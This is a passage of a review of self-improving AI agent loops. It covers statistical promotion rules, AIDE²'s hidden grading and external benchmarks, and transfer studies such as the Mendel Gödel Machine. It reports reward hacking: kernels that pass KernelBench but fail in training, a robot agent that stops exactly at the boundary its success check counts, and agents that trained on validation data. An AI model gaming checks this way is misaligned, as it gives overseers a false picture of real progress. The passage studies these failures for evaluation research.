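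By round 100, after five promotions, more than 2 trillion such histories are possible. The limit δ falls to about 6 × 10⁻²¹, and the smallest detectable gain rises to about 6.9 points, or roughly 169 wins to 31 losses. Detecting a gain of 2.7 points at that stage would take about 13,200 tasks. The formula is an approximation for large evaluation sets, and the exact sign test is slightly more lenient.

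Small benchmarks eventually can't provide enough evidence to promote a new version. The Darwin Gödel Machine used at most 200 tasks, so two versions that disagreed on 10% of them would differ on 20. At round 1, a candidate would have to win 18 of those 20 to pass. At round 100, after five promotions, even winning all 20 would fall far short.

Some of this strictness is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of threshold rules, the required evidence must grow at a similar rate with the number of promotions. Their proof constructs an improver that uses the harmless-rewording trick but learns only from promotion decisions. It attaches each harmless change to a tiny real improvement, chosen so that the promotion decision shows whether the harmless change happened to raise the score on the evaluation set. It then combines the harmless changes that did so into a candidate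 with no real advantage, which passes if the threshold has risen too slowly.

REUSE protects only against chance gains. The evaluation tasks must still be a random sample of the work the developer cares about, and the grader must be unbiased.

### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with seven other rules on Covertype, a dataset that describes patches of forest by 54 features, such as elevation and soil type. The system being improved was a conventional classification program, not a language-model agent, and it predicted whether a patch had one particular type of tree cover. In each of 200 rounds, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to the program, such as a different learning rate or a smaller set of features.

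An evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples determined the promotions. The researchers estimated true gains on 50,000 further examples that no rule could use, and counted a promotion as false if it brought no gain there. They ran every rule 30 times at each evaluation-set size. Five of the rules show the main differences:

- Best-of-K promotes the highest-scoring candidate if it beats the current version.
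- The Darwin-style rule does the same, but it chooses which earlier version to edit in roughly the way the Darwin Gödel Machine does.
- The PACE-style rule tests each candidate at the 5% level, using a standard paired test in place of the series of bets.
- The Bonferroni rule divides the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible tests, so a candidate needs a probability below about 0.00003.
- REUSE follows the procedure described above, with one addition that affects the comparison.

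| Rule | Evaluation examples | Promotions in 30 runs | False promotions | Optimism gap (points) | True gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 2,000 | 390 | 75 | 0.43 | 7.04 |
| Darwin-style | 2,000 | 193 | 34 | 0.06 | 3.89 |
| PACE-style | 2,000 | 193 | 4 | 0.31 | 6.45 |
| Bonferroni | 2,000 | 38 | 0 | 0.21 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 2,000 | 97 | 0 | 0.05 | 7.02 |
| Best-of-K | 10,000 | 426 | 71 | 0.15 | 7.19 |
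| Darwin-style | 10,000 | 217 | 18 | 0.01 | 4.03 |
| PACE-style | 10,000 | 243 | 3 | 0.10 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni | 10,000 | 194 | 0 | 0.10 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 10,000 | 177 | 0 | 0.06 | 7.19 |

Nearly a fifth of best-of-K's promotions were false with the smaller evaluation set. The larger set hardly reduced the number of false promotions, but it cut the optimism gap by about two thirds. A likely reason is that best-of-K keeps promoting until the remaining differences are tiny, and more data only makes those differences smaller.

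Even the larger gap of 0.43 points is small. If the program's accuracy was around 80%, its standard error on 2,000 examples was about 0.9 points. Picking the best of 1,600 candidates that were no better than the original would then have produced an apparent gain of about 3 points, if their errors were independent. But the candidates were variants of one program and probably misclassified many of the same examples, so much of the sampling error cancelled when they were compared.

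The Darwin-style rule had almost no optimism gap because, according to Sun and colleagues, it optimised poorly. It gained little on any set of examples. This result is weak evidence about the Darwin Gödel Machine itself, which had a very different task.

A plain 5% test on each candidate removed most of the false promotions. The Bonferroni rule removed all of them, but it reduced progress substantially with 2,000 examples and slightly with 10,000. Neither rule protects against the improver adapting to its scores, which it could see under both. Yet all 232 of the Bonferroni rule's promotions were true improvements, so adaptation seems to have caused little trouble in this experiment, and the argument for REUSE's extra protection is mainly mathematical.

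The counts are also inexact. If two programs disagree on 5% of cases, their difference on 50,000 examples has a standard error of 0.1 points, so a few promotions with tiny effects may be mislabeled. Even with no false promotions among 97, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

### What false promotions cost

Best-of-K made 75 false promotions with the smaller evaluation set but still finished with 7.04 points, about the same as REUSE's 7.02. On this evidence, a developer who cares only about the final program has little reason to prefer the stricter rule.

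The averages make REUSE look slightly better than its typical run, because four of its 30 runs gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, more than any run of the other rules. The other 26 averaged about 6.5. The median run gained 6.9 points with REUSE and 7.2 with best-of-K.

REUSE also had an advantage over the other rules, because it first improved a draft using 20,000 separate development examples and submitted the draft to the evaluation set only when it looked clearly better on those examples. In a further ten runs, it consulted the evaluation set about four times per run, so its error limit never became very strict. When Sun and colleagues tried a version that tested one candidate in every round, with 2,000 examples, it made only one promotion per run on average. REUSE's good result is therefore probably due largely to the large development set, and a developer of coding agents may have nothing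 comparable.

A separate experiment isolated the test's contribution. The researchers cut the development set to 500 examples and relaxed the screening to let poor candidates reach the evaluation set. REUSE rejected all nine candidates that brought no improvement. Without the test, the same procedure made six false promotions in ten runs, the worst of which lowered accuracy by 0.56 points. The final gains were again similar.

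False promotions did little lasting harm on Covertype because real improvements were plentiful. The worst one under best-of-K lost 0.89 points, and later promotions made up for such losses. ZayxShawn's weakest agent had no real improvements to offset its losses, and it declined.

Best-of-K also has drawbacks that final accuracy does not measure. With 2,000 examples, it replaced the program 13 times per run, while REUSE replaced it about 3 times. If engineers have to review and deploy every new version, best-of-K gives them about four times as much work. Almost one in five entries in its record of successful changes is wrong, which matters if the improver uses that record to plan later changes or a developer copies the recorded changes to another system.

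A developer using best-of-K also cannot tell from the evaluation set how much of the gain is real. REUSE gives a lower bound on the real gain by comparing the final program directly with the original. It certified an average gain of at least 3.1 points with 2,000 examples and 5.3 points with 10,000. The bound was below the measured true gain in all 60 runs.

All of these results come from one classification task with cheap, exact grading. Sun and colleagues propose testing coding agents and model training next. Such agents often give different results on repeated attempts, and each attempt can be expensive.

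### Less overfitting than theory allows

Machine-learning researchers have reused benchmarks for years with less harm than worst-case theory would suggest. That theory assumes an improver that exploits every accident of the evaluation set. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) review the main evidence in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models scored lower on the new images, but improvements on the old tests largely carried over. In the same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants could adapt to the public ranking but not to the final one. They found little sign of substantial overfitting.

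Bertran and colleagues think this happens because good machine-learning strategies are short. A successful recipe may consist of a familiar type of model, a training method and a few settings, which leaves little room to encode the peculiarities of a particular test set. To check this, they had Claude Opus agents develop models for eight datasets, some over several hundred attempts, with access to their scores on a validation set. On all eight, the scores on separate test data closely followed the validation scores.

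Another agent then summarised each strategy in at most 32 tokens, or about two dozen words, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the strategy from that summary and the training data. The fresh agent's result was within 5% of the original, or better, at 38 of 41 points in the runs.

The researchers also replaced the scores with a single bit of feedback indicating whether the agent's latest model had beaten its best so far. This is a stricter form of the Ladder. On all eight datasets, the agents did as well as they had with full scores, or slightly better. Withholding scores, as REUSE does, may therefore do little to hinder an improver.

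Like REUSE, this one-bit method has a guarantee based on counting the possible sequences of decisions. With 5,000 validation examples and at most 50 attempts, the basic bound on the error is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh record-setting model. The bound applies to each model's score, but the method still accepts every new record, so an individual promotion can be false. Progress is certain only when the error ranges of two models do not overlap.

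Agents can overfit badly under other conditions. When Bertran and colleagues gave them direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, some agents trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate test data. At all 38 of these points, fresh agents working from short summaries failed to reproduce the validation result. They also failed at 6 of the other 64. A failed reproduction could therefore be a warning sign of overfitting, at least of this blatant kind.

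The reassuring results also come from large evaluation sets. Bertran and colleagues used sets of at least 5,000 examples, while ZayxShawn's agents relied on 40 problems. Chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a score on 40 tasks has about 11 times the standard error of a score on 5,000 tasks of the same kind. Developers of coding agents usually use sets closer in size to 40 than to 5,000, because each task can take many minutes and cost several dollars. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost per task, testing one agent once on 5,000 tasks would cost about $29,000, more than the system's entire run cost.

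## AIDE² and its three levels of testing

A research agent may spend hours and several dollars on each task, so its developers can rarely evaluate it on thousands of tasks. For its system AIDE², Weco AI, a company that sells AI agents for optimising code, instead hid the deciding score from the agent being improved. It then tested a few of the resulting versions on benchmarks not used in the run. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*.

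### Public scores, private grades and external benchmarks

AIDE² has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a working program and a score to improve, such as the accuracy of a model the program trains. The agent edits the program, runs it, reads the resulting score, called the public task score, and tries again. When its budget runs out, it returns the version it considers best.

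AIDE² then scores the returned program on hidden data from the same task. It runs each task several times, and the agent's private grade is the average score over all tasks. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the current version's code. The rewrite replaces the current version only if its private grade is higher.

The two scores can disagree because the inner agent can fit a program to the public data. Across three runs of AIDE², about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current version on the public score, so a loop that relied on that score would have promoted them.

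The private grade is still a development score, because AIDE² uses it to choose among rewrites. The outer agent also studies the evaluation output when it plans the next rewrite. An audit therefore needs a third level of testing, outside both loops.

| Level | Who sees the score during the run | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Public task score | The inner agent | Which program to refine and return |
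| Private grade | The outer agent | Which rewrite to promote |
| External benchmarks | Neither agent | Nothing |

The private grade is based on three kinds of tasks: training machine-learning models, writing heuristics for contest-style optimisation puzzles, and improving other agents' harnesses. Srikanth and colleagues chose varied tasks so that general methods would do better than tricks for a single task.

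The outer agent was Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years. It used Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The outer agent stayed the same throughout the run, and a separate test of whether a discovered agent would be better at rewriting agents was inconclusive. The production agent was also the human-engineered baseline in the comparisons below.

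### Equal budgets

Every candidate has the same dollar budget for a given task, which covers both the model's tokens and the computing time of the programs it writes. Without this limit, a rewrite could raise its grade just by making twice as many attempts. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score has this weakness, since its better agents cost more to run.

With a fixed budget, a method that makes extra model calls has to improve the score at least as much as spending the same money on more search would. The outer agent proposed several forms of voting among solutions, and AIDE² kept none of them. The best of three majority-vote variants scored 0.031 below the current version. In its analyses, the outer agent repeatedly noted that the extra calls left less money for search. A shorter prompt, by contrast, leaves more money for further attempts.

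The budget covers running a candidate but not the search that produced it. A higher grade at equal cost shows that the new agent does more with each dollar, but not that the improvement was worth the cost of proposing and grading 99 rewrites.

### Seven promotions in eight days

The run began with a pared-down version of AIDE, Weco's open-source research agent. Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and AIDE² accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the human-engineered agent on the same tasks.

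Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the three AIDE² runs averaged 4.3. Under the idealised assumptions that Chen and colleagues set out, a loop that tests 99 useless proposals accepts 4.2 of them on average. This comparison assumes that all three runs had the same length. About 11% of such useless loops would accept at least seven proposals, so the earlier run's count of seven isn't remarkable by itself.

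The figure of 4.2 is a rough guide. Some proposals had bugs and never received a grade, which lowers the expected number. If a third of the proposals had failed this way, it would be 3.8. The versions also share some of their errors because AIDE² grades them all on the same tasks. Many of the rejected rewrites scored far below the current version, and a harmful rewrite is less likely to win by luck than one that has no effect, so the number expected by chance is probably lower than 4.2.

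The timing of the promotions is more encouraging than their number. A useless loop would make 1.3 promotions on average after the 25th proposal. The eight-day run made five, which would happen in about 1% of useless loops. However, the cut-off at 25 is one of many possible choices, and this was the most successful of the three runs.

For luck alone to raise the grade by 0.075 over 99 proposals, the standard deviation of the grade's error would have to be about 0.03. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within noise, which doesn't settle whether luck alone explains the gain.

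### Results on the external benchmarks

Scores on the external benchmarks did not affect which rewrites AIDE² kept, so neither lucky selection nor fitting to the selection tasks can explain a gain on those benchmarks. The external results therefore provide most of the evidence that AIDE² produced a better agent.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports an experiment in which such a check took only a tenth of the loop's nominal evaluation budget. It scored just the first and last versions on 64 unused items, which removed the bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error was still as large as a typical gain, so a small check can be unbiased but too imprecise to show whether the agent improved.

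Srikanth and colleagues tested the starting agent (version 0), the best agent from the first half of the run (version 47), the final agent (version 85) and the human-engineered agent. They used four benchmarks:

- **ALE-Bench** contains optimisation problems from the programming contests of the site AtCoder. The agents attempted 10 problems, with 10 runs each.
- **MLE-Bench** contains machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. The agents attempted 22, with three runs each.
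- **FML-Bench** contains tasks from realistic research codebases, on subjects such as privacy and continual learning. The agents attempted all 18, with three runs each.
- **WeatherBench 2** supplied one task, improving the core of a physics-based weather model, with three runs. Nothing like it appeared among the selection tasks.

The table gives each average with one standard error. Higher is better throughout, but the four scales differ.

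| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench (%) | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Version 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Version 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Human-engineered | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Version 85 clearly beats the starting agent on the first three benchmarks, by about seven standard errors on ALE-Bench and between three and four on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. A transfer ratio or an optimism gap can't be calculated, because these benchmarks and the private grade use different scales. For example, nobody can say how many ALE-Bench points a rise of 0.075 in the private grade should bring.

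The comparison with the human-engineered agent is more mixed. Version 85 is far ahead on ALE-Bench, but the human-engineered agent was a weak baseline there, doing no better than the pared-down starting agent. On MLE-Bench the lead is 0.014, about one standard error, and on FML-Bench the two agents are level. Weco's best evidence that this production agent is strong also comes from FML-Bench, where it scored above six other research agents, although the leading ones were close together. The paper's description of the overall result, "matches or exceeds", is fair.

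WeatherBench 2 shows the largest gain and has the fewest runs. Versions 47 and 85 found the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods in all six of their runs. The starting agent and the human-engineered agent each found a comparable solution in at most one of three runs. The later versions were evidently more reliable on this task, but one task isn't enough to tell how they would do on other scientific software.

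Version 47 scored slightly higher than version 85 on two of the four benchmarks, MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, though both differences are within the error. The two promotions after step 47 brought a clear external gain only on ALE-Bench. The private grade rose at both promotions, so anyone who followed only that grade would have seen steady progress in the second half of the run, even though most of the external gain had come in the first half.

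The gains also carried over to other models. With a larger budget of $20 per run, Srikanth and colleagues compared versions 0 and 85 of the harness on ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench using Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Version 85 did better with each model on both benchmarks, except with Fable 5 on MLE-Bench, where the difference was within one standard error. On ALE-Bench, the inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with version 85, while Fable 5 scored 1796 with version 0.

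Part of this advantage comes from a basic flaw in the starting agent, version 0, which put its entire history into every prompt. At the larger budget, 48 of its ALE-Bench runs ended early because the prompt no longer fit in the model's context window.

### Fast kernels in real training loops

An agent that succeeds by raising scores might also learn to exploit them. Srikanth and colleagues tested for this on KernelBench, a set of tasks unlike any of the selection tasks. The agent writes replacements for standard kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor. KernelBench checks that each new kernel produces correct output and times it in isolation on a fixed input.

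A kernel can be fast in that test and useless in practice. The researchers therefore placed the agents' kernels in programs that train three kinds of neural network: GPT-2, a vision transformer and a convolutional network. They recorded reward hacking when two conditions held:

1. The kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast as the original in isolation.
2. Inside the training program, it either crashed or kept less than half of that speedup.

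A kernel that runs twice as fast by itself but slows training down would count, whether or not the agent had tried to game the test. The researchers scored 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program, averaging the speeds over three runs. The rate was 55% for version 0, 39% for version 47, 32% for version 85 and 39% for the human-engineered agent.

These percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 of the 38 pairs. The fall from 21 to 12 is 24 percentage points. If the results were independent samples, the standard error would be 11 points and the 95% interval would run from about 2 to 45 points. But every agent faced the same 38 pairs, so a pair-by-pair comparison would be more informative. The totals would be the same if nine pairs improved and none got worse, or if 15 improved and six got worse. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about 0.4% of the time in the first case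 and 8% in the second. One kernel may also appear in more than one training program, in which case the 38 pairs contain less information than 38 separate tests.

The hacking rate therefore probably fell between the first version and the last, but this is not firmly established. The drop from 39% to 32% is only three pairs, far too few to show that version 85 hacks less than version 47 or the human-engineered agent. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software company's blog post about Weco's July announcement, gives earlier figures of 63% for the starting agent, 34% for version 85 and 42% for the human-engineered agent. The order is the same, but the starting agent's rate differs by 8 points, about as much as its standard error.

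An agent could also lower its reward-hacking rate by writing fewer fast kernels, because a kernel that doesn't pass the 1.02 threshold can't count as reward hacking. The average speedup inside the training programs would show whether the kernels had become more useful.

Srikanth and colleagues emphasise that the loop never optimised for less reward hacking. That is true of the kernel test, but the private grade rewarded programs for performing well on data the agent couldn't see, which is a closely related property. One would hope that such a grade would reduce reward hacking, so the decline is less surprising than it may seem.

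### What the agent changed

The starting agent always refined its highest-scoring program, so nearly all its work could descend from one early draft. Version 85 divides its attempts among five strategies, including a conservative one and an aggressive rewrite. It chooses among them using a standard formula that balances strategies that have done well against those it has rarely tried. Every fifth step, it continues the best program so far under a different strategy, which can help it get past a stall in refinement while keeping a good solution.

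Version 85 also replaces the full history in its prompts with a short summary. When at least 15% of its programs fail, it includes up to three recurring error messages. Late in a run, its prompts were about 7 times shorter than the starting agent's on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench.

Under a dollar limit, shorter prompts can leave money for more attempts, which explains some of the gain but not all of it. FML-Bench limited steps instead of cost, and version 85 still beat the starting agent there by 4.9 points. Part of that difference may be because five of the starting agent's 54 runs ended early when their prompts grew too long.

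Other changes were meant to make the agent more robust. Every prompt that asks for code now includes a reminder that hidden data will decide the score. To guard against lucky results, a rule penalises programs whose scores lie far from the median of the top candidates. Noqta presents this rule as part of a three-layer defence against reward hacking, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the external runs, they found it had never changed which program the agent chose.

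The agent also repaired one task's hidden-data scoring script, which crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed. Version 85 contains a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues note that AIDE² repaired the script rather than exploiting it, and Noqta calls this "a moment of unexpected integrity". A simpler explanation is that the repair was a way to raise the grade, since a crash presumably denied the agent credit for cases it had solved.

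Versions with and without the patch also faced different conditions on that task, so some of the grade's rise to 0.778 could come from the patch instead of better research. The external results don't have this problem. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine's tool-use markers, a scorer outside the agent's reach would be safer.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes another self-improving research agent that also had a faulty scorer. Of 104 attempts, 39 beat the public score of the version they started from, but eight of those gains came wholly or partly from the faulty scorer, which the developers later fixed.

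### Noise, cost and a commercial interest

AIDE² has two sources of noise. The inner agent's search differs from run to run, and the score of the program it returns can also vary. Running each candidate more times would reduce the error, but grading is already the main expense.

Cost also limited the external tests to versions from the eight-day run, so Srikanth and colleagues did not test the final agents of the two shorter lists of promotions. The results therefore support the claim that this run produced a better agent, but they provide little evidence of how often other runs would.

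The final agent's code is complex and hard to interpret. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which parts produce the gains and which are unused leftovers from earlier steps, and they expect this to make the agent harder to fit into a commercial product. Testing version 85 with one component removed at a time would help, but it would take many more runs.

All five authors work for Weco, which supplied the system, the human-engineered baseline and the comparisons between them. *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*, a page about a talk by co-founder Zhengyao Jiang, describes the company's platform for the same kind of automated code optimisation. Weco has an interest in a strong result, although the paper reports the tie on FML-Bench and the inconclusive improver test. Another team could check the external results without repeating the eight-day run if it had the four agents' code.

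## Gains that did not carry over to new tasks

AIDE²'s private grade and its external benchmarks used different scales, so nobody could calculate what share of the development gain had carried over. Coding benchmarks usually report the percentage of tasks solved, which makes the comparison easier, though not exact. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) developed an agent on one coding benchmark and then tested it unchanged on two others. The agent's score rose by 42.4 points on the development tasks and by 10.0 and 13.3 points on the other two benchmarks.

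### The Mendel Gödel Machine

Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) changes an agent's harness but not the model's weights. It uses the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which favours agents whose descendants score well. In both older systems, each change is based on the record of one failed attempt, which may have failed for reasons specific to its task.

MGM can also compare two attempts. It can give an agent its own attempts at two different tasks and ask for a weakness that recurs in both, or give it another agent's attempt at the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the failing agent tries to adapt that approach to its own code. Liu and colleagues designed these comparisons to produce general improvements. They also kept the benchmark's private tests out of the loop, which was not done for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

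The researchers ran MGM and HGM from the same starting agent, using the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 60 Polyglot tasks. Each run created 24 new agents and made 200 evaluations. In each evaluation, one agent attempted one task, so the average agent attempted only eight. They then froze the best agent from each run and tested it on parts of SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks and larger codebases, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

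| Benchmark | Role | Starting agent | HGM's agent | MGM's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | Development | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Outside test | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Outside test | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

MGM's transfer ratio is 10.0 / 42.4, or about 0.24, for SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 / 42.4, or about 0.31, for Multilingual. HGM gained 27.1 points on Polyglot, and its transfer ratios are −0.13 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.06 for Multilingual.

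A rise of 42 points on 60 tasks is far too large to be luck, but the results on new tasks are less certain. The percentages are consistent with subsets of 60 tasks each, which would mean that MGM's agent solved 6 more tasks than the starting agent on Pro and 8 more on Multilingual. If the two agents' results were independent, the combined gain of 11.7 points would have a standard error of about 6 points, but the true error is probably smaller because both agents attempted the same tasks. HGM's apparent decline on Pro amounts to two tasks, which is too few to show that its changes did harm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

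### Comparing gains on different scales

A transfer ratio of 0.24 would mean that three quarters of the improvement did not carry over if a point on SWE-bench Pro were worth as much as a point on Polyglot. But the two benchmarks have different starting scores and different kinds of tasks, and other reasonable ways of measuring the same gains give very different ratios.

| How to measure the gain | Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | Multilingual | Ratio for Pro | Ratio for Multilingual |
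|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 42.4 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Relative to the starting score | 83% | 60% | 32% | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Relative to the room left for improvement | 86% | 12% | 23% | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Transfer to Pro looks better than transfer to Multilingual on one measure and worse on the other two. None of the three measures is the correct one, so a report that gives a ratio should also give the original scores.

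The ratio of 0.24 may make MGM's transfer look worse than it was, because harness changes may bring smaller gains on large codebases even with direct development. Liu and colleagues didn't run MGM on SWE-bench Pro, but on 60 tasks from the related SWE-bench Verified, it raised the score from 68.3% to 78.3%. The Polyglot agent gained the same 10.0 points on Pro without any development there. The comparison is rough because Verified left less room for improvement.

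Comparing two methods on the same outside benchmark avoids most of these difficulties. MGM's agent solved twice as many Pro tasks as HGM's, a much wider lead than one would expect from its 15-point lead on Polyglot.

Liu and colleagues also ran the agents developed on SWE-bench Verified with two DeepSeek models. MGM's harness raised the score from 50.0% to 66.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 45.0% to 75.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both gains exceed the 10 points achieved with Qwen. However, the tasks were the same 60 that had guided development, so the experiment tests whether the harness helps with other models but not whether it helps on other tasks. V4-Pro also scored 23 points below Qwen with the starting harness, so that harness may have worked badly with the DeepSeek models, and fixing the mismatch could explain part of the gain.

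### Gains that shrank or never appeared

In their October 2026 census of 90 studies, Chen and colleagues found 22 whose own audits confirmed the development gains only in part or not at all. This is not a failure rate, because 64 of the studies paired no audit with their development scores and so could not have shown a divergence.

The sharpest contrast between development and outside scores comes from a test of RRSI (regularised recursive self-improvement), a method for evolving agent harnesses. The researchers ran it without its regularisers, the restrictions that discourage the search from fitting its development data too closely. The resulting harness scored 92.8 on the development tasks, the highest of any version they compared, but its average on outside tasks was 40.3, within a point of the original harness. A team that ranked the versions by development score would have chosen this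 one. The result applies only to RRSI without its regularisers.

ECG-RSI, which works on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), improved less on external benchmarks with each round. Over three rounds, its error rate on the data used for feedback fell from 39.63% to 21.33%. On seven external benchmarks, it gained 13.07 points in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third. Performance declined on three of the seven in the third round.

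A single transfer ratio for the whole run would hide the fact that about four fifths of the external gain came in the first round. The three external gains add up to 16.5 points and the error rate fell by 18.3 points, so the ratio would be about 0.9 if both figures start from the original system. A team deciding whether to pay for a fourth round needs the gain from the latest round on each benchmark, and here those gains give little reason to continue.

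More rounds of self-improvement can also make a system worse. DataFoundry, a system that prepares training data, did best after two rounds, and a third cut its score on finance tasks from 66.1 to 58.3.

### The robot that stopped at the boundary

The robot-skill loop described earlier never completed its target task in 123 rounds, although every accepted change had passed replays, paired trials and a held-out task. Those checks sensibly guard against a skill that works only in the scenes where the agent developed it.

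The problem was how the checks defined success. They scored individual steps using privileged state, meaning exact information about the scene that the robot does not receive. One step was to reach an object, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the boundary that counted as reaching it. If that boundary is 5 centimetres from the object, a gripper that stops there passes the check but can't pick the object up.

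Fresh scenes and new tasks can't expose this fault if the same test decides whether the robot has reached the object, because the loophole works wherever the object is. The fault showed up in a count of completed target tasks, which stayed at zero throughout while the checks on separate steps kept showing progress.

The study also recorded about two human repairs to the harness for every skill change the loop accepted. Even if the robot had eventually succeeded, its developers couldn't have credited the loop alone. Chen and colleagues recommend that researchers record such repairs alongside the system's own changes.

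Faulty success tests are a particular risk in robotics because the evaluator often depends on sensors. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that an automatic check of a grasp can miss failures its sensors don't detect. Learning then reinforces the error, and the robot repeats it on real hardware. Restoring the old software doesn't repair anything the robot has broken.

### Five degrees of generalisation

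SWE-bench Pro differs from Polyglot in task difficulty, codebase size and the projects it draws on. A low transfer ratio doesn't show which of these differences caused it. In *SelfImprove-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) separate such differences by using games, because they can control a game's difficulty and content.

The researchers used six games in three pairs. The games in each pair depend mainly on one ability, either exploration, reasoning or planning. An agent plays a series of games and revises itself after each new one. The researchers compared three ways of revising. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons. AHE changes the prompt, tools and control code. HyperAgents has a separate improver edit the agent's code. Most levels have 18 results, one for each method on each game, but the published results for the last level cover only HyperAgents.

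| Level | What the revised agent plays | Results that improved |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | A game instance it has played before | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | New instances of the same game at the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder instances of the same game | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | The other game that depends on the same ability | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A game that depends on a different ability | 5 of 8 |

Gains were common on new instances and much less reliable on a different game. The count at G0 is low, even though an agent should do best on instances it has already met, possibly because G0 uses a different baseline. G1 to G4 compare the final agent with the original one, while G0 compares an agent with the version that existed just before it first met that instance, and that version may already have improved.

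To compare games with different scoring, Xu and colleagues calculate the share of the available headroom that an agent closes:

headroom closed = (new score − old score) / (reference score − old score)

An agent that rises from 0.2 to 0.4 with a reference score of 1 closes 25% of its headroom. Measuring change this way makes games more comparable, but the figure becomes unstable when the old score is close to the reference. On MC, one of the exploration games, AHE's replay score fell from 0.903 to 0.728, which counts as −179%. The same fall from 0.5 would count as −35%.

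The percentage of headroom closed also depends on the reference score. HyperAgents closed 100% of its headroom on new instances of the game Farm, but the other scores imply that the reference was its own final score. The 100% therefore means that HyperAgents did best among the three methods and doesn't show that it played perfectly.

Results at one level did not reliably predict results at the next. On Farm, HyperAgents scored higher than AHE at the training difficulty (1.179 against 1.080) but lower on harder instances (0.942 against 1.069). Transfer between the two reasoning games, Hero and Sweepmine, also depended on direction. With all three methods, agents that practised on Hero improved at Sweepmine, but agents that practised on Sweepmine got slightly worse at Hero.

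Some agents scored higher after practising on a different game than after practising on the game they were tested on. HyperAgents, for example, scored 1.191 on Farm after practising on Combat and 1.179 after practising on Farm. The five levels describe how a test differs from the practice tasks, but they aren't a strict scale of difficulty. Small samples may explain some of the irregularities, since the tests on MC and the other exploration game used only five fixed tasks per game.

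### Losses on other abilities

Transfer tests measure whether an improvement extends to new tasks, but they can miss damage to abilities that nobody was trying to improve. In *RSI-Env*, Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured such damage in an agent that could change both its harness and its weights. The agent began with the model Qwen3.8-27B and a minimal harness, and each run could last up to 30 hours.

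In one run, the researchers asked the agent to improve its knowledge, without naming a benchmark or showing it any scores. A separate controller accepted every update that was valid and could run. Benchmark results therefore didn't affect which updates were accepted, so the four tests below all serve as audits.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions or tasks | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
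| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 500 | 82.0% | 88.0% | +6.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 198 | 65.2% | 53.0% | −12.2 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 30 | 53.3% | 66.7% | +13.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Practical work on a computer | 89 | 12.4% | 5.6% | −6.8 |

On SimpleQA, the benchmark closest to the goal, the score rose to 85.0% and then to 88.0%, which Qu and colleagues present as sustained improvement across updates. The score on GPQA Diamond fell by twice that gain. The average of the four benchmarks barely rose, from 53.2% to 53.3%, so a team that watched only the average would have missed both changes.

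The changes on SimpleQA and GPQA Diamond are each at least about 2.5 standard errors, if the before and after results are independent. The changes on the two smaller benchmarks could easily be chance. The GPQA Diamond drop is the largest in 12 runs on that benchmark, so some of it may be bad luck.

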